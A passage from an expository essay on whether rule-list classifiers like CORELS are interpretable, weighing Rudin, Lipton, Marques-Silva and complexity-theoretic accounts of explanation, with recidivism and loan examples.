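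*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) examines three theories of how people avoid intractable problems: by making good use of limited resources, by choosing from a set of simple heuristics, or by relying on many specialised modules. All three rely on evolution to produce such a mind, which moves the intractability problem to evolution without solving it. A learning program can play a role similar to evolution's by producing only rule lists for which why-not questions are easy to answer. The hard computation then happens during training, as it does with CORELS.

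### Reading the model itself

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Added explanations can misdescribe the model. A sparse rule list needs none, because a person can read all of it and see exactly how it decides. In a 2022 survey, Rudin and colleagues describe interpretable models as ones constrained to be easier for people to understand, with constraints that vary by field. On this view, a list with 2,055 rules would not count as interpretable just because it is a rule list.

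In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), Marques-Silva calls the existence of interpretable models a misconception, because explanations read from them can contain any number of unnecessary features. He also questions the practical value of the many programs that search for optimal interpretable models.

The Broward County list predicts "no" for a 19-year-old woman with no previous offences. The manual recipe for why questions takes the first condition that fails in each of the three rules, which gives sex, age and number of offences. Age is unnecessary, because having no previous offences is enough to make the last two rules fail. So the recipe can give a redundant answer even for this list, but the answer is correct, and anyone who rereads the three rules can shorten it. The possibility of unlimited redundancy in long lists is a poor reason to reject a list this short.

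Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several ideas that this dispute tends to run together. Three of them concern transparency, or how the model works:

- Simulatability: a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the learning algorithm behaves.

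Post-hoc explanations are a separate category. They give useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

Rule lists can do well on simulatability, because producing a prediction takes only one pass down the list. They do less well on decomposability, because although each condition may be clear, what a rule contributes depends on all the rules above it. Algorithmic transparency depends on the learner. It is higher for CORELS, which proves that its lists are optimal, than for a greedy learner.

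Finding a flip means searching through predictions that the model hasn't made, which isn't part of simulating a prediction. A flip fits better among the post-hoc explanations. A rule list can therefore be transparent in Lipton's sense even when its why-not questions are hard, and the NP-completeness result doesn't refute the claim that rule lists are easy to simulate.

However, Lipton thinks that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees may be less transparent than compact neural networks. He notes that what counts as reasonable time is subjective, but thinks that human limits leave it uncertain by only a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed for one prediction, since a decision tree can be huge while each path through it stays short. A rule list lacks this advantage for inputs that reach the default rule, because a person has to check every other rule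 first.

Simulation may not be enough for someone affected by a decision. Lipton discusses European rules under which people should be able to contest automated decisions, and infers that a useful explanation must give them a way to do so. Suppose the loan applicant at 0000 sees that R1 applied and proves that the lender recorded b wrongly. R6 applies to the corrected input, 0100, so the applicant is still refused. The applicant could tell from R1 which facts to dispute, but not whether winning the dispute would help. Anyone who recommends rule lists because they let people challenge decisions must therefore address why-not questions too.

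### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

Barceló and colleagues formally define one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. They use the term "c-interpretable" to distinguish this definition from the everyday meaning of "interpretable".

The definition doesn't rank the models overall, because perceptrons do better than decision diagrams on smallest sufficient explanations and worse on counting inputs. Barceló and colleagues note that most definitions of interpretability refer to people and are subjective, and they test whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs. They don't claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability. The measure agreed with those beliefs in their main comparison, where both trees and perceptrons did better than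 neural networks on most questions.

Rule lists are an exception to this agreement, because the measure ranks them level with neural networks on the same questions. Marques-Silva concludes that the common belief is wrong, but the measure covers only how the work grows with the size of the model. It leaves out how large the model has to be, which matters for people. The rule list with 20 pairs of features has 20 short rules, while every equivalent tree has more than a million leaves. Any person would rather have the list, even though the measure favours trees.

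Ordyniak and colleagues take a more limited position. They ask which explanations each kind of model supports and how much computation those explanations take, rather than dividing models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. They found it counter-intuitive that contrastive explanations are so much harder to compute for rule lists than for decision trees, and suggest that how a model organises its rules can matter more than how simple each rule looks.

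They also advise caution about drawing immediate practical conclusions from complexity results, but maintain that the choice of model strongly affects whether explanations are feasible at scale. Bassan and colleagues expect no direct social effects from their work, which is mostly theoretical.

NP-hardness does not prove that explaining a model takes exponential time, although Ordyniak and colleagues write that even models designed to be interpretable can require it. Problems that are equally hard in the worst case can also differ in difficulty in practice. Changing a prediction is formally as hard for rule lists as for boosted trees, but in tests by Yu and colleagues, a solver took dozens of times longer to explain the boosted trees than the rule lists.
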